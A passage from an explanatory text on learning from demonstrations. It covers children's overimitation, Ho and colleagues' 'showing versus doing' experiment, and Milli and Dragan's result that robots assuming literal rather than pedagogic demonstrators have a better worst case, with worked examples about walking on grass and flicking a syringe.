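| Everything that ends in the last action works | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| First action varies, but the adult is teaching | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children in the second group used a two-action sequence that they had never seen by itself. None of the taught children in the fourth group did, although they saw the same actions and results. The number who copied everything rose less, from 10 to 14, and nearly half of the taught children did something else. The experiment is therefore better evidence that teaching makes children reluctant to drop a step than that it makes them copy the whole sequence.

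Learning from a teacher has its own drawback. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching speeds up learning by limiting the possibilities that children consider, "for better and for worse". It also isn't always clear what counts as a sign of teaching. The older children in the study by Marsh and colleagues copied more useless steps when the demonstrator had not looked at them, even though eye contact is often thought to be such a sign.

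### Showing a task and doing it

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared the two situations, and *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes and reanalyses one of the experiments. In that experiment, sixty people moved through a grid to a goal worth ten points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted two points. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and then move through a different grid, and that the learner's points would add to their pay.

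People who were teaching crossed tiles of several safe colours more often than people who weren't, and sometimes walked in loops on safe tiles. They walked the loops to show the learner that the colour was safe, not because the task required it. A learner that dismissed the loops as a habit would miss this information, and one that took them as the goal would walk in loops itself. So a deliberate detail can be information about the task that the learner should use but not copy. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain how pauses, repetition and exaggeration can show an observer which parts of a performance are essential and which are incidental.

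*Showing versus doing* reports that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also benefits from such teaching, even though it assumes that people are simply doing the task. A robot could go further and assume that people are teaching it. Milli and Dragan illustrate the risk with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and must learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both people take the pavement.

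Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. That probability falls to one in three if the robot assumes the person was just walking, and to zero if it assumes the person was teaching, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was in fact just walking, a robot that assumed teaching has inferred a ban from an arbitrary choice of route.

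To compare the two assumptions, suppose (with invented figures) that a short cut across the grass will later save the robot ten minutes if grass is allowed, and do damage worth three minutes if it isn't. The robot that assumes the demonstrator was walking normally will take the short cut after either demonstration, because a one-in-three chance of saving ten minutes outweighs a two-in-three chance of doing three minutes' worth of damage. The robot that assumes the demonstrator was teaching will take it only if the demonstrator walked on grass. The table shows the average benefit in minutes.

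| Demonstrator | Robot assumes ordinary walking | Robot assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Is just walking | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Is teaching | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about the two mismatches. Let $U$ be the benefit that the person and the robot share. Then, in any task of this kind,

$$U(\text{teacher, assumes ordinary}) \;\ge\; U(\text{ordinary, assumes teaching}).$$

The proof has two steps. First, a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary demonstrator, because the teacher is trying to help it. Second, with an ordinary demonstrator, that robot does at least as well as any other, because its assumption is correct. The conclusion is that it may be safer to assume that people are just doing the task.

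The theorem guarantees a better worst case, but not a better average. In the table, the robot that assumes ordinary walking never averages less than 3.5 minutes, while the robot that assumes teaching can average as little as 2.5. The robot that assumes teaching does better overall if more than 40% of demonstrators are teaching. A learner with good evidence that someone is teaching would do much worse by ignoring it.

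The human data support the cautious assumption more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan had programs use the paths from the grid experiment to guess which colours were safe. The guesses were significantly worse when a program wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed they were just doing the task. Even when people were trying to teach, the program that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, though the difference was not significant.

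Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways, and some hardly do it at all. The model of a teacher fit only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the model of someone doing the task. In simulations, this much variety lowered the accuracy of the program that assumed teaching, but only to 90%, which would still have beaten the other program. So real teachers must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified. A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted people's movements much better but didn't improve the guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at working out what they want.

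### Keeping a detail without demanding it

An unexplained step is more likely to be a deliberate part of the task if it took effort, if nothing in the surroundings forced it, and if the person knew the task and was choosing what to show. It is less likely to be if the same person sometimes skips it, or if another competent person succeeds without it. Effort alone is weak evidence because habits can take effort too, like the porter's habit of taking a slightly longer corridor. Success without the step is also limited evidence. The puppet rang the bell without the extra step, but the bell would have sounded the same whether or not the game had a rule requiring it.

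A learner that remains unsure can weigh the stakes, as with the corridor that had a 1% chance of being off limits. Suppose flicking the syringe takes one second and also has a 1% chance of preventing harm as bad as a 500-second delay. The expected harm of leaving it out is five seconds, more than the second it takes to copy, so a robot should copy the flick even though it is probably pointless.

That is a reason to perform the step, but not to reject every performance without it. It is enough for the reward to penalize skipping the step as much as a five-second delay. The robot will then flick the syringe when this takes one second, but not when it would have to put down another instrument and take 30 seconds.
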